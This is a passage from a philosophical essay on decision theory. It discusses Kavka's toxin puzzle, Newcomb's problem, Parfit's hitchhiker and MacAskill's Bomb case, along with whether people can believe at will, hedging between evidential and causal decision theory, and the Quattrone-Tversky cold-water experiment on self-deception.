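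The toxin passes this test, since a day's illness and a million dollars are better than neither. Gauthier knows that many people will think drinking it is mad. He asks them to imagine lying strapped to a couch all night, with a tube set to deliver the toxin in the morning. If the billionaire accepted this as proof of intention, going through with it would be worth it for a million dollars. Deciding to drink earns the same million without the night on the couch.

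If Gauthier is right, Kavka goes wrong at step 2, because you do have a good reason to drink. Anyone who believes this can form the intention without hypnosis or self-deception. The same reasoning applies to someone who commits to one-boxing before the predictor examines her. Keeping the commitment will probably leave her with $1,000,000, whereas without it she could have expected about $1,000 plus a small chance of much more. She can sincerely believe that leaving the thousand is rational. But a person who first hears of the problem when standing in front of the boxes has no earlier commitment to honour, a difficulty Spohn also faced.

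### Does a good plan make each step rational?

Levy agrees with Gauthier that it is rational to intend to drink the toxin, but denies that this makes drinking it rational. Gauthier says the plan of intending to drink and then drinking is rational because it has a better outcome than never forming the intention. Levy applies the same test to the act. Drinking has a worse outcome than not drinking, so by that test it is irrational. To avoid this conclusion, Gauthier needs to explain why outcomes should settle which plan is rational but not which act is, and Levy finds no argument for this in Gauthier's work.

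Believing that acts inherit their rationality from plans would be useful, because anyone who believed it could collect the million. But as Parfit objected to Gauthier's earlier argument, a theory's usefulness doesn't show that it is true.

Levy also considers whether the intention might count as a promise to oneself. He thinks such a promise, made only to get rich, creates at most a practical obligation. The promise was meant to serve your interests, and once the money is in the bank, pouring the toxin away serves them better.

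Gauthier could answer that he judges ways of deliberating by their outcomes, and acts by whether good deliberation selects them. That position is consistent, but it gives a committed causal decision theorist little reason to change her mind. The belief Gauthier describes would allow someone to sincerely intend to drink, but a person who doesn't already find it plausible can't adopt it for the money.

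Edward McClennen reaches a similar position in his book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). The book is about what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* calls dynamic choice problems, in which each choice in a series seems sensible but the series as a whole serves the person badly. A "myopic" planner ignores that her preferences will change. A "sophisticated" planner predicts what she will want later and discards any plan she wouldn't carry out, as Kavka's clear-headed person does when she gives up on the million. A "resolute" planner adopts the best plan and carries it out because it was her plan.

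According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, a chapter on McClennen's view, a plan must be defensible both when the person makes it and when she acts on it, so her later self isn't asked to make a sacrifice for her earlier one. The plan is defensible at both times because coordinating her choices saves resources that she values at both times. For example, a causal decision theorist would pay up to $979,000 for a pill that made her a one-boxer before the prediction, while a resolute chooser can get the same benefit without paying.

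This works well when the later self still has something to gain from the plan. The toxin drinker doesn't, because by the afternoon she has the million and has already avoided the trouble of binding herself. The plan looks good to her only if she thinks about how it has gone as a whole, and Levy would say she should think about what to do next. *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (Mele 1996) also criticises Gauthier and McClennen on the connection between rationally forming an intention and rationally carrying it out.

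### Bratman and the second glass of wine

Bratman thinks plans matter a great deal, but unlike Gauthier, he doesn't think that you should drink the toxin. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman (1999) says that people have too little time and attention to keep deliberating from scratch, and that they can't organise their lives unless they can predict what they will do. Alberts reports in *Bratman on Intending* that Bratman considers resolute choice too restrictive, since it stops people from revising a plan when their ranking of the options has changed. Bratman also thinks that the sophisticated planner gives in too easily.

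Bratman (2005) tries to find a position between the two in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*. He describes someone who has a policy of drinking one glass of wine at dinner, because a second would spoil her evening's work. Halfway through dinner she would prefer a second glass, just this once. Bratman thinks there is a presumption in favour of following through on a policy, but that a present preference normally overrides it. Sticking to the policy regardless would be "policy worship". It is still rational for her to refuse the wine, because she knows she would later regret drinking it and would be glad if she had refused.

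If you pour the toxin away, you will wake up the next day rich, healthy and without regret, so Bratman's test gives you no reason to drink it. In *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, Hinchman (2017) points out another difference from ordinary temptation. A tempted person expects her preferences to shift temporarily as the time to act approaches. Your preference about the toxin doesn't shift, because you never wanted to drink it, even when you wanted to intend to drink it.

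The regret test is harder to apply to Newcomb's problem. Suppose a woman plans to one-box but takes both boxes at the last moment and finds the opaque one empty. She will be sorry that she wasn't a more reliable one-boxer. Whether she should also regret taking the thousand depends on whether the opaque box would have been full if she had left the thousand behind, which is what one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about.

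### The golf swing

Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, think the final act shouldn't be separated from the plan at all. They compare one-boxing to a golf swing. A golfer's follow-through comes after the ball has left the club, so it can't affect where the ball goes. But golfers need it, perhaps because the human body can't hit the ball properly and then stop. Viger and colleagues imagine a golfer with a strained shoulder who reasons that the ball is already on its way, whether well or badly struck, and that following through will only hurt. She hits one bad shot after another, and her reasoning looks just like the dominance argument.

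Viger and colleagues argue that a rational person's beliefs, desires and intentions mostly fit together, and that a decision is rational for her only if it fits with them. The predictor in Newcomb's problem is reliable because she detects the same psychological make-up that later produces the person's choice. The choice is therefore the last stage of a process that was already under way when the predictor examined the person. Viger and colleagues offer this as a friendly amendment to Spohn, since the person no longer needs to have decided by then. The person can change her mind several times afterwards, provided the predictor could tell where the process was heading.

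They also use it to defend a backtracking conditional. If a one-boxer who won the million had taken both boxes, they say, her earlier states of mind would have been different and the box would have been empty. Lewis would instead imagine a tiny miracle that turned her into a two-boxer at the last instant and left the past unchanged. Viger and colleagues object that such a choice would conflict with her psychological history and so be irrational.

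The argument applies only to the person the predictor examined. If she falls ill and a friend takes her place, Viger and colleagues agree that the friend should take both boxes and hope that the original contestant was a dependable one-boxer. They also discuss a "second-guessing" one-boxer, who convinces herself that she will take one box. At the last moment she reasons that the predictor must have been convinced too, so the million is there and she can take both. A good predictor will foresee this, so a belief in one-boxing that lasts only until the predictor leaves won't earn the million.

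But coherence seems to support two-boxers just as well. Someone who has accepted causal decision theory all her life, tells the predictor so and then takes both boxes is being consistent. Viger and colleagues need to add that she should do whatever reliably gets the most money, which is the old argument from the one-boxers' wealth. The one-boxer's case also differs from the golfer's. The golfer physically can't leave out the follow-through without spoiling the shot, but a one-boxer who is suddenly persuaded by the dominance argument can still reach for the second box. Changing one's mind in response to an argument isn't usually incoherent. The predictor's record suggests that people seldom do this without the predictor foreseeing it, but not that it would be irrational.

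### Paying after the benefit has arrived

The toxin drinker can check her bank balance before she drinks. The agent in Parfit's hitchhiker also knows that she has already received the benefit. She is dying in the desert when a driver offers to take her to town if she will withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine and give it to him when they arrive. He can't force her to pay, but he is very good at telling whether people will. He drives her to town, and she must decide at the cash machine whether to pay him.

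Causal decision theory tells her to keep the money, since she is already safe. Evidential decision theory agrees, because paying would no longer be news about whether she gets rescued. The trouble is that the driver leaves people who reason like this in the desert. Suppose that he is right 99% of the time and that survival is worth $1,000,000 to her. For someone who would pay, the prospect of meeting him is worth

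0.99 × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) = $989,010

and for someone who wouldn't, it is worth

0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

Yudkowsky and Soares count it in favour of functional decision theory that its followers pay without having to bind themselves beforehand. Gauthier's test also tells her to pay, because being alive and $1,000 poorer is better than being dead. On his view, she can tell the driver sincerely that she will pay, and still believe it when she gets to the machine. Bratman's test seems to let her off, as she would be glad of the extra $1,000 the next day. (Most people would feel that they owed the driver his money, but that is a reason of gratitude or honesty, and the puzzle is about what is left without such reasons.)

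The transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem is similar, except that the agent may also see that things have gone badly and the box is empty. Viger and colleagues point out that someone who can look first has four strategies. The averages below assume that the predictor is right for 99% of people who make the same choice whatever they see, and fills the box at random for everyone else.

| Strategy | If the million is there | If it isn't | Average payoff |
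| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always take one box | Leaves the $1,000 | Leaves the $1,000 | $990,000 |
| Always take both | Takes everything | Takes the $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Do what the predictor expected | Leaves the $1,000 | Takes the $1,000 | $500,500 |
| Do the opposite | Takes everything | Leaves the $1,000 | $500,500 |

The predictor is always right about people who do whatever she predicted and always wrong about people who do the opposite, so Viger and colleagues conclude that the transparent case doesn't fit the original description of a predictor who is 99% accurate about everyone. They think that always taking one box is still best if people who do the opposite are rare enough to preserve her overall accuracy.

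Gauthier's test doesn't quite support that strategy. If the committed one-boxer sees a million dollars, she is better off than she would have been without her commitment, so she leaves the thousand. If she sees an empty box, keeping her commitment would leave her with nothing, when she could have expected at least $1,000 without it. So she takes the thousand, which puts her in the third row of the table and costs her nearly half a million dollars on average.

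Gauthier noticed a similar problem with his farmers. Suppose that exchanging help has a 0.8 probability of being worth 8 to the first farmer and is otherwise worth nothing, while harvesting alone is worth 5. Exchanging help has an expected value of 6.4, so she should want to give her neighbour an unconditional assurance, since no weaker one will persuade him. But if the exchange turns out to be worth nothing to her, she should break the assurance according to the test. Knowing this, she can't give it sincerely. Gauthier's solution is to let people adopt general policies. Someone with a policy of keeping such assurances can accept a loss on one occasion if the policy as a whole still leaves her better off than having no policy.

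Gauthier limits this by arguing that nobody can sincerely make an "apocalyptic" threat, one that would bring utter disaster on the person who carried it out. However unlikely she was to have to carry it out, no benefit from the policy could make up for the disaster, so carrying it out would not be rational. Gauthier had previously defended the rationality of nuclear deterrence, but he says here that his argument for it was mistaken.

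### Bomb

William MacAskill's Bomb case, from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, is about a commitment without that limit. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will certainly burn slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you to find out which you would take. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted Right, and left it empty otherwise. She is wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note saying that she predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

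Functional decision theory recommends taking Left, because if your procedure's output were "Left", the simulation's would have been too, there would have been no bomb, and you would have saved $100. Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend taking Right.

MacAskill thinks that any plausible decision theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: if you are certain what state the world is in and what each option will give you, you should choose the option that gives you the most. Taking Left in Bomb violates this principle, as do leaving the thousand when you can see the million and paying the driver at the cash machine. Anyone who believes that the last two acts are rational must already reject the principle, but the consequences of rejecting it are much worse in Bomb. Someone who one-boxes only when the box is opaque doesn't violate it, because she doesn't know what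 the box contains.

Abram Demski, replying to MacAskill in the comments, says that a decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it, which he calls its "construction". We should then judge agents by how well they do across all the situations the construction can produce. Almost everyone disposed to take Left finds no bomb and pays nothing, while almost everyone disposed to take Right pays $100. Even if you would give a trillion dollars not to burn to death, avoiding a one in a trillion trillion risk of it is worth only a trillionth of a dollar. Demski compares someone who complains about the bomb to a gambler who took a bet at trillion-trillion-to-one odds in his favour and lost. He relies on updateless decision theory, a relative of functional decision theory that chooses the policy that looks best before any observations are made.

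MacAskill objects that people who follow this standard would ignore what they learn. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but after tasting both you prefer hummus. He says that by your original expectations you should choose avocado. Demski has a good answer, which is that even by those expectations, the best policy was to taste both and eat whichever you liked. But Bomb is different, because the policy that looked best beforehand requires taking Left even after you have seen the bomb.

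In another exchange in the comments, one commenter says that before opening her eyes, a selfish person would want to commit herself to taking Left. Another replies that she didn't commit herself, so she may as well take Right. Gauthier would presumably agree, and would release her even if she had committed herself, because saving $100 could never make up for burning to death. Demski's standard applies whether or not she has made a commitment, so meeting it takes much more than keeping her plans.

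It is also hard to imagine believing the story while looking at the bomb. Suppose you firmly intended to take Left, and thought beforehand that there was a one-in-a-billion chance the predictor was a fraud who gave everyone a bomb. Finding the bomb would then make fraud about a million billion times more likely than an honest mistake. One commenter makes this point and recommends taking Right. Philosophers can stipulate that you have no such doubts, but our reactions to the case may still depend on those doubts.

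### Keeping a commitment one thinks irrational

"Commitment theory", a proposal published in July 2026, tries to keep functional decision theory's recommendations without claiming that the recommended acts are rational. It starts from the agreed point that people can often gain by committing themselves in advance, and suggests that they make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Decision theory would then study which choices are rational, and commitment theory would study how people should make their future selves act irrationally.

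The follower of commitment theory pays the driver even though she thinks doing so is obviously irrational. In a version of Bomb where the Right box holds only a glitter bomb that will take hours to clean up, she weeps, rages at the dead predictor and takes Left out of loyalty to her past self. The proposal leaves open, as an empirical question, whether a real person could follow through in a case like that. It compares her to someone who tells herself in the evening to get up early, and does so although she doesn't feel like it in the morning. But the early riser may still think in the morning that getting up is sensible. *Guard against temptation*, a paper on willpower, asks how anyone can be motivated to follow a plan that goes against their current judgement, and the follower of commitment theory has this problem whenever keeping her commitment makes her worse off.

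She also has to answer Kavka's argument. If nobody can rationally intend to do what they believe they will have no good reason to do, then someone who expects paying the driver to be irrational can't sincerely plan to pay him. Commitment theory can avoid this if loyalty to one's past self is itself a reason, and the proposal does describe such loyalty as a way of "acting correctly" that lies outside decision theory. But then she cares about something besides the money. Kavka allowed for this when he mentioned the strange people who take pride in never releasing themselves from a promise to themselves, and he thought such a promise could help them win the million.

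If breaking her commitment would trouble such a person more than $1,000 would please her, a causal decision theorist can tell her to leave the thousand, even when she can see the million. She can sincerely believe that this is rational for her, because taking the thousand would make her worse off. She would take the bomb for the same reason only if she found the thought of letting her past self down worse than burning to death.

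## Whether one can choose to believe, and how much belief is needed

Someone who feels no loyalty to her past self needs another way to get the million. If the dominance argument has convinced her that two-boxing is rational, the obvious approach is to try to change her mind. Suppose she learns a week in advance that the predictor is coming. She then has a million-dollar incentive to convince herself, before it arrives, that one-boxing is rational.

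### What the million is a reason for

In *The Wrong Kind of Reason* (2005), the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi describes a similar predicament. Your life depends on testifying convincingly that the butler did it, but you don't think he did, and you are a terrible liar. Believing him guilty would save you, which looks like an overwhelming reason to believe it. Yet you can agree that the reason is overwhelming and still not believe he did it, because all you have come to believe is that it would be *good* to believe it.

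Hieronymi explains this by treating a reason as something that bears on a question. The butler's desire for revenge bears on whether he did it, and if you settle that question with a yes, you thereby believe he did it. The threat to your life bears on whether the belief would be good to have. Settling that question gives you an opinion about the belief, but not the belief itself. This is close to Parfit's distinction between epistemic and practical reasons, but it also explains why practical reasons have so little grip. However convincing they are, they answer a different question. (They may still be reasons of a sort. Sharadin (2015), in *Reasons Wrong and Right*, counts an offer of payment for admiring someone as a reason to admire them, though of a different kind from their generosity.)

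In Newcomb's problem, the million can be two kinds of reason to believe that one-boxing is rational. As a reward for the belief, it shows only that the belief would be good to have. But one-boxers also argue that one-boxing is rational because people who do it get rich, which treats the money as a reason to one-box. Causal decision theorists think this is a bad argument, but on Hieronymi's account a bad reason can still be the right kind of reason, as long as the believer takes it to bear on whether the belief is true. So someone who believes that one-boxing is rational because one-boxers get rich may have been persuaded by the argument, perhaps wrongly, rather than adopting the belief to get the money.

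Hieronymi also notes that a belief's usefulness is occasionally evidence for its truth. Suppose you are interviewing people to run a propaganda campaign, and one candidate leaves you thinking how good it would be to believe that she is the best person for the job. Her skill in making that belief appealing suggests that it is true. The usefulness of believing that one-boxing is right would likewise be evidence for that belief if the correct theory of rationality had to be useful to believe, but a causal decision theorist has no reason to grant that.

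### Why people can't believe at will

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can acquire a belief just by choosing to, the way most people can picture a pine tree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024) surveys the debate. David Hume thought that people can't believe things at will, but on his account this seems to be just a fact about people. *Deciding to Believe Without Self-Deception* compares it to our lack of control over hiccups.

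Bernard Williams argued in "Deciding to Believe" (1973) that the obstacle lies in the concept of belief. Bennett, in *Why is Belief Involuntary?*, quotes his main argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Beliefs aim at truth, so to believe something is to take it to be true.
2. Someone who could believe things at will could do so whether they were true or not.
3. She couldn't know that she had acquired a belief in this way and still regard it as something she took to be true.
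4. So, whenever she succeeded, she would have to think that she hadn't done it.
5. But then she could never know that she had the ability, as she would have to if she really had it.

Bennett's answer is a story about a community called Credam, whose members occasionally will themselves to believe something because it would be good to believe it. They always think there is some evidence for the belief already. They will themselves to find it more probable, then forget having done so. If a friend later tells a Credamite what he did, the Credamite either disbelieves the friend or accepts the story. If he accepts it, he usually loses the belief, and then he remembers having willed it. So every Credamite knows that he sometimes believes at will, but he can never remember acquiring any of his present beliefs that way.

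The Credamites meet Williams's demands, because they know they can believe at will without knowing of any current use of that ability. Bennett doesn't think they are possible, since he agrees with Williams that nobody can believe at will, but he thinks Williams hasn't shown why. Williams also argued that beliefs about the world must be regularly connected with what people perceive. Bennett replies that this must be true of most such beliefs but needn't be true of every one. He adds that both arguments, if they worked, would also rule out beliefs produced by hypnosis, which Williams accepted as possible. Bennett then tries to find a better explanation of why nobody can believe at will, and reports that he failed.

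A two-boxer from Credam would be well placed to win the million. Credamite volunteers paid to adopt beliefs deeply at odds with everything else they think always fail. But she wouldn't have to change her mind about boxes, predictors or causes to believe that one-boxing is rational. The view also has able defenders, so she probably already thinks it has some merit. She would only have to find their arguments a little more convincing and forget her reason for wanting to.

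Real people may have a limited version of this power. Roeber, in *Evidence, Judgment, and Belief at Will*, argues that none of the standard objections shows that a person can't believe at will when the considerations on each side are evenly balanced, which he calls an "equipollent" case. Somebody who has read the literature on both sides and is evenly torn might be in that position. This power wouldn't help the woman with a week to prepare, because the dominance argument has convinced her, so the two sides don't look balanced to her.

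She could settle for acceptance, but she would then still think one-boxing is irrational. L. Jonathan Cohen's *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992) asks whether a jury's verdict should declare what the jurors involuntarily believe or what they voluntarily accept. Bennett suspects that philosophers who seem to say belief is voluntary, such as Descartes and John Henry Newman, mean an act of assent rather than a change in how likely something seems.

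### Acting like a believer

Blaise Pascal advised people who wanted to believe in Christianity but couldn't to keep pious company, read holy books and pray, which, in the words Bennett quotes, "will dull your mind and make you believe". Someone who wants to believe that one-boxing is right could do something similar. She could spend time with functional decision theorists, reread their best papers, avoid Joyce's arguments for two-boxing and practise turning down small sums of money.

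Williams's argument isn't aimed at this kind of plan, in which a person chooses to do things that might cause a belief, much as people choose to do things that might make them fall asleep. Bennett sees nothing incoherent in even a much faster method. A person might snap her fingers in a certain way and find herself convinced that tomorrow will be sunny, though nobody can actually do this.

The social theorist Jon Elster pointed out that such a plan works only if the person forgets why she adopted it. The two-boxer who took a pill to change her beliefs had the same problem, and the Credamites' protective forgetfulness solves it.

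I think Elster's condition is too strict for someone whose plan is mostly to read. Bennett mentions that a Credamite who discovers what he did will sometimes keep the belief, because he has since come across evidence for it. Similarly, the case for one-boxing could convince a reader who remembers that she only opened the book for the money, and her reasons would still be of Hieronymi's right kind. Many people have come to believe something in this way, through a course they took for the credits.

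The reading list should bother her. She chose it because she expected it to persuade her, so she should expect it to seem stronger than a balanced selection would. To correct for this, she would have to read the replies, and then her plan may fail. And if the company and the practice changed her mind, rather than the arguments, Elster is right that she will need to forget how she came to believe.

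### Beliefs that make themselves true

Wanting to believe something is ordinarily irrelevant because the belief will be true or false regardless. The philosopher David Velleman is interested in exceptions, where whether a belief is true depends on whether you hold it. A trustworthy billionaire might, for example, promise to give you a million dollars if and only if you believe you will become a millionaire. Whether or not you expect to become one, you will be right.

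According to lecture notes by the philosopher Richard Holton (*Free Will XV*), Velleman takes an intention to be an agent's belief that she will do something as a result of that very belief. She may be in a position to affirm either of two incompatible things about what she will do, and whichever she affirms will be true. Velleman calls this "epistemic freedom".

Of the four things a one-boxer might believe, "I will one-box" is the one that fits. If believing it would lead her to leave the thousand, she needn't wait for evidence. (One might still hesitate, since knowing that a belief will be true once you hold it isn't quite the same as seeing that it is true.)

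For a two-boxer, the belief may not lead to the act, because however sure she is that she will one-box, she still thinks she ought to take both boxes. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, compares predicting that you will lose a match with deciding to throw it. You expect to lose either way, but a prediction rests on evidence, such as your opponent's form, while a decision rests on whatever you think counts in favour of losing. Epistemic freedom lets the two-boxer believe without evidence that she will one-box, but it gives her no reason to leave the thousand, the same difficulty the toxin drinker had. So even if concern for truth doesn't stop her from believing that she will one-box, she may be unable to decide to do it.

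The other three claims don't become true when somebody believes them:

- "One-boxers end up richer" is true already, and she already believes it.
- "One-boxing is rational" is a claim about the standard for choosing. Believing it may change what she does, but not whether what she does meets the standard. If a billionaire paid her a million dollars for this belief, she would be rich and no more likely to be right.
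- "My choice makes a difference to what is in the box", understood causally, stays false however firmly she believes it. If she acquires the belief before the predictor examines her, the *belief* may help to fill the box, but her later choice still won't.

### Predicting a choice while making it

Some philosophers think that a person deliberating between two options shouldn't have any credence about which she will take, so she shouldn't even believe "I will one-box." Spohn wrote in 1977 that "probably anyone will find it absurd" to assign probabilities to things one can do or not do as one pleases. Hájek quotes this in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* and replies that he doesn't find it absurd.

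Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues from betting. Suppose a woman prefers two-boxing, and somebody offers her a ticket that pays $10 if she takes both boxes. She should be willing to pay any price up to $10, because she can buy the ticket, take both boxes and collect. If her bets measure her credence, she is certain that she will two-box. But then one-boxing is no longer a serious possibility for her, and a theory of rational choice has nothing left to rule out. Levi prefers to say that she has no credence about what she will choose. He calls such a credence a "useless epiphenomenon" for her deliberation, though he doesn't claim that having one would be incoherent in itself.

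The ticket does seem a poor way to find out what she expects. Liu and Price (2019) explain in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* that the philosopher Frank Ramsey defined credences by the bets people would accept. This definition works for trains and the weather, but a bet on her own choice adds a bonus to one of her options, so her response reveals something about her preferences and nothing about her expectations. On Ramsey's definition, then, she has no credence about her present choice, though Liu and Price point out that it is trivial to change the definition so that she has one.

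Hájek ties credences to bets less tightly. He imagines a diner who hasn't yet decided what to drink. She thinks she is more likely to have red wine than red wine followed by port, and more likely to have either than a shot of petrol. He also disputes Levi's inference that if she is certain what she will choose, her other options are unavailable. A person can be sure that she will choose rationally while still deliberating to find out which option is rational. And even if the diner is certain that she will have the red, she is still *able* to have the white.

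Banning these credences would also affect beliefs about other things. Hájek's example is a man choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, whose wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a credence about where he will go, he can't have one about whether she will worry. In Newcomb's problem, the opaque box is in the wife's position. If *x* is the chooser's credence that she will one-box, and the predictor is 99% accurate about each kind of person, her credence that the box is full should be

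0.99*x* + 0.01(1 − *x*) = 0.01 + 0.98*x*

If *x* has no value, all she can say is that the probability of a full box is somewhere between 1% and 99%.

The ban on assigning probabilities to one's own choices matters less than one might expect, because a causal decision theorist takes both boxes whatever the probabilities are, and an evidential decision theorist needs only the probability of a full box *given* each act. In a passage Liu and Price quote, Ramsey remarked that one can have a degree of belief in one thing given another without having a definite degree of belief in the other. Hájek has long argued that conditional probabilities aren't always ratios of ordinary ones. If so, Noonan's two-boxer, who is certain of his own decision, can still think that a million is likely given one-boxing. The ban matters more for Pruss's argument, which starts with someone who is confident that she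 will one-box, and for Carl in Damascus, who must estimate where he will go before he can work out where he would survive.

Hieronymi describes what she calls the "happy cases". Suppose your best friend is confident that you will adopt a child, and you trust her judgement, so you are confident too. You still haven't decided, because you don't yet see the reasons as she predicts you will. As you come to see them that way, you don't need to suspend your confidence in her, and if anything it grows.

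She thinks people confuse being certain of something with thinking it is beyond their control. A person with a genetic condition may have a 30% chance of developing an illness and be unable to change it. In the happy cases, by contrast, the outcome is certain but depends on a decision. For a causal decision theorist, the contents of box B are like the genetic condition, and her choice is like the adoption. She can be sure that she will one-box and still have that decision to make.

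Joyce also thinks deliberators can have credences about their acts. But he holds that a rational agent, while deliberating, may ignore her evidence about what she is likely to do. Liu and Price argue that this puts him much closer to Levi than he supposes. Joyce counts an intention as a kind of belief, whereas Ramsey would have distinguished the two. If Liu and Price are right, both sides can agree that someone who decides to one-box can then sincerely say "I will one-box". They disagree about whether to call her state of mind a belief before she has decided.

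### How little belief might be enough

Perhaps she only needs to doubt that two-boxing is rational, without believing that one-boxing is. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue in *The Evidentialist’s Wager* that a person unsure which decision theory is correct should hedge. If much more is at stake under one theory than under another, she should give the higher-stakes theory extra weight, even if she thinks it is probably wrong.

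Their method is easy to apply to Newcomb's original sums. By the evidential calculation, one-boxing is better by $979,000. By the causal calculation, two-boxing is better by $1,000. Let *c* be her credence in EDT, and suppose the rest of her credence is in CDT. One-boxing then comes out ahead if

*c* × $979,000 > (1 − *c*) × $1,000

which is true whenever *c* is above 1 in 980, or about 0.1%. (The same numbers came up for a functional decision theorist who was unsure how the predictor worked. Here she may know exactly how the predictor works, and what she is unsure about is which theory is right.)

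So to justify taking both boxes, she has to be about 99.9% confident in CDT. That is a lot of confidence in a theory when about a fifth of the decision theorists in the PhilPapers survey favoured one box. MacAskill and colleagues add that the argument also works for FDT, so someone with a little credence in each of the two theories can count both towards the total.

She can't raise her credence at will either, since Bennett's question was about any change in how probable a person finds something. But she may not have to, because most two-boxers who have met a few clever one-boxers already think there is at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that one-boxing is right.

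MacAskill and colleagues support hedging with a case in which the transparent box is empty. Taking one box and taking both are then equally good under CDT, while one-boxing is better by $980,000 under EDT, so it seems clear that someone with 90% credence in CDT and 10% in EDT should one-box. But if she simply ought to follow the correct theory, and that theory is CDT, there is nothing wrong with taking both.

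In another of their cases, a $5 book from the year 10,000 reveals the correct decision theory. With lives at stake, it seems reckless for the agent not to buy it. Yet CDT implies that she would do better to save the $5 and two-box at once, and EDT that she would do better to save it and one-box at once. Buying the book makes sense only if her uncertainty about the theories should affect what she does.

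Somebody who one-boxes as a hedge can sincerely think that the correct theory probably recommends two-boxing, and that she ought to take one box given that she might be wrong. Similarly, a doctor who thinks that a patient probably doesn't have meningitis may treat him for it anyway, without convincing herself that he is ill, because missing it would be so much worse than treating him needlessly.

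MacAskill and colleagues argue from a version of the problem in which an altruist faces a transparent box holding one dose of a cure for a fatal disease and an opaque box holding ten doses or none. With a 99% accurate predictor, EDT favours one-boxing by 8.8 lives and CDT favours two-boxing by one. An altruist with only 1% credence in EDT would need the evidential stakes to be 11.25 times higher to favour one-boxing. But many other people, now or in the future, may face similar decisions and reason as she does. If her one-boxing raised the probability that each of them one-boxes by just one percentage point, 1,025 of them would be enough. The causal stakes would stay the same, because she can't influence their choices. With Newcomb's original sums, 1% credence is enough for a selfish person even without these other people.

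### Whether the stakes can be compared

The calculation puts $979,000 from one theory and $1,000 from another on the same scale. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty know that such comparisons can be hard. Someone torn between a theory that tells her to kill one person to save five and a theory that forbids killing has no obvious way to compare how much is at stake under each. MacAskill and colleagues reply that EDT and CDT are easier to compare because they agree about what is valuable. Both theories value a dollar equally and differ only in the probabilities they multiply that value by.

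I find this persuasive as a comparison of outcomes, but a causal decision theorist can object that the $979,000 isn't a difference in outcomes. On her view, it measures how much better one piece of news would be than another, and no choice of hers could gain or lose it. She may grant that EDT has some chance of being right and still deny that a dollar of expected news should count as much as a dollar of expected effects. It is hard to say how much less it should count, but the discount would have to be very steep to change the result. If a dollar of expected effects counted as much as ten dollars of expected news, she would still one-box with a credence in EDT of just over 1%. If it counted as much as a hundred, she would need a little over 9%.

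MacAskill and colleagues also consider the objection that their scale is biased towards EDT. A similar bias can arise in population ethics, between theories that value total welfare and theories that value average welfare. If the scale gives both theories equal stakes in a world with one person, the total view has more at stake in every larger world and nearly always wins. The case of an evil twin shows that their scale doesn't favour EDT in this way. You can take a box that may hold $20,000 for charity, either alone or with another that holds $10,000. Your twin makes the same choice with half the money, and gives his winnings to an organisation that undoes the charity's work dollar for dollar. He reduces the evidential stakes from $9,600 to $4,800, while the causal stakes remain $10,000.

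The required credence is also suspiciously small. If the opaque box might hold a billion dollars instead of a million, a credence in EDT of about one in a million would be enough. In Pascal's original wager, too, a big enough prize makes almost any credence decisive. Some people will take this as a reason not to let tiny credences in theories guide their choices, though a person who gives EDT a 10% chance of being right can ignore the problem.

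MacAskill and colleagues think the hardest objections are to hedging itself. "Rational" was supposed to mean whatever the correct decision theory recommends, so it isn't clear in what other sense a person ought to hedge. Nozick suggested in 1993 that both theories have real authority, and that the weights a person gives them should measure how much authority each has rather than how likely each is to be correct. That would avoid treating either theory as a mistake, but it would no longer describe a person who is unsure which theory is true.

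A rule for acting under uncertainty about decision theories is itself a kind of decision theory, and she can be uncertain about that as well. She might give some credence to a rival rule called "My Favourite Theory", under which people follow whichever theory they find most probable and ignore the stakes. Under that rule, she would take both boxes even if she thought CDT only 51% likely to be right. To weigh that rule against hedging she needs a third rule, and so on. MacAskill and colleagues assume that this regress has some solution, but they don't offer one.

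## Experiments on people who act as if their choice could change the outcome

Few people who behave like one-boxers have ever weighed one decision theory against another. Since the 1980s, psychologists have put volunteers in situations where an act could be a good sign about something it couldn't affect, and many volunteers have chosen that act. It is much harder to establish what they believed when they chose it.

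### Cold water and a healthy heart

Quattrone and Tversky's *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (1984) reports the best-known of these experiments, which involved 38 students. According to PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023), the students thought they had signed up for research on the psychology and medicine of athletics. Each held a forearm in cold water until the pain became intolerable. The experimenters then told them that people are born with one of two types of heart, and that the worse type shortens life. They told half the students that people with healthy hearts can bear the cold for longer after exercise, and told the other half the opposite. None of this was true. The students then exercised for about a minute and put their arms back in the water.

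Most participants changed their tolerance in whichever direction they had learned was healthy. Exercise alone can't explain this, because it would presumably have changed tolerance in the same direction in both halves of the group.

The students' heart type was as fixed as the contents of box B. The case is even closer to the smoking gene case, and the tickle defence applies in the same way. A student who knows that she is holding on in order to look healthy should realise that her time in the water is no longer much evidence about her heart.

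The students' answers afterwards fit this. Dinámicas Grupales reports that 29 of them denied having tried to change their result and nine admitted it. About 60% of those who denied it thought they had the healthier heart, compared with 20% of those who admitted it. Stanford University News Service also reported that those who admitted it had less confidence in the diagnosis. Tversky told the news service that people must deny to themselves that they made an effort before they can conclude that they are healthy, which is close to Elster's point about forgetting.

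But 20% of nine people is about two, so this comparison is fragile. The students also sorted themselves into deniers and admitters, so the comparison wasn't controlled. Someone who already felt sure of her health may have found it easier to overlook how hard she was trying.

### Trying without knowing it

Quattrone and Tversky thought that many of the deniers believed they hadn't tried to shift their tolerance, but also believed, without being aware of it, that they had. This follows the psychologists Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim's definition of self-deception, in which a person holds two contradictory beliefs, is unaware of one of them, and has a motive for staying unaware.

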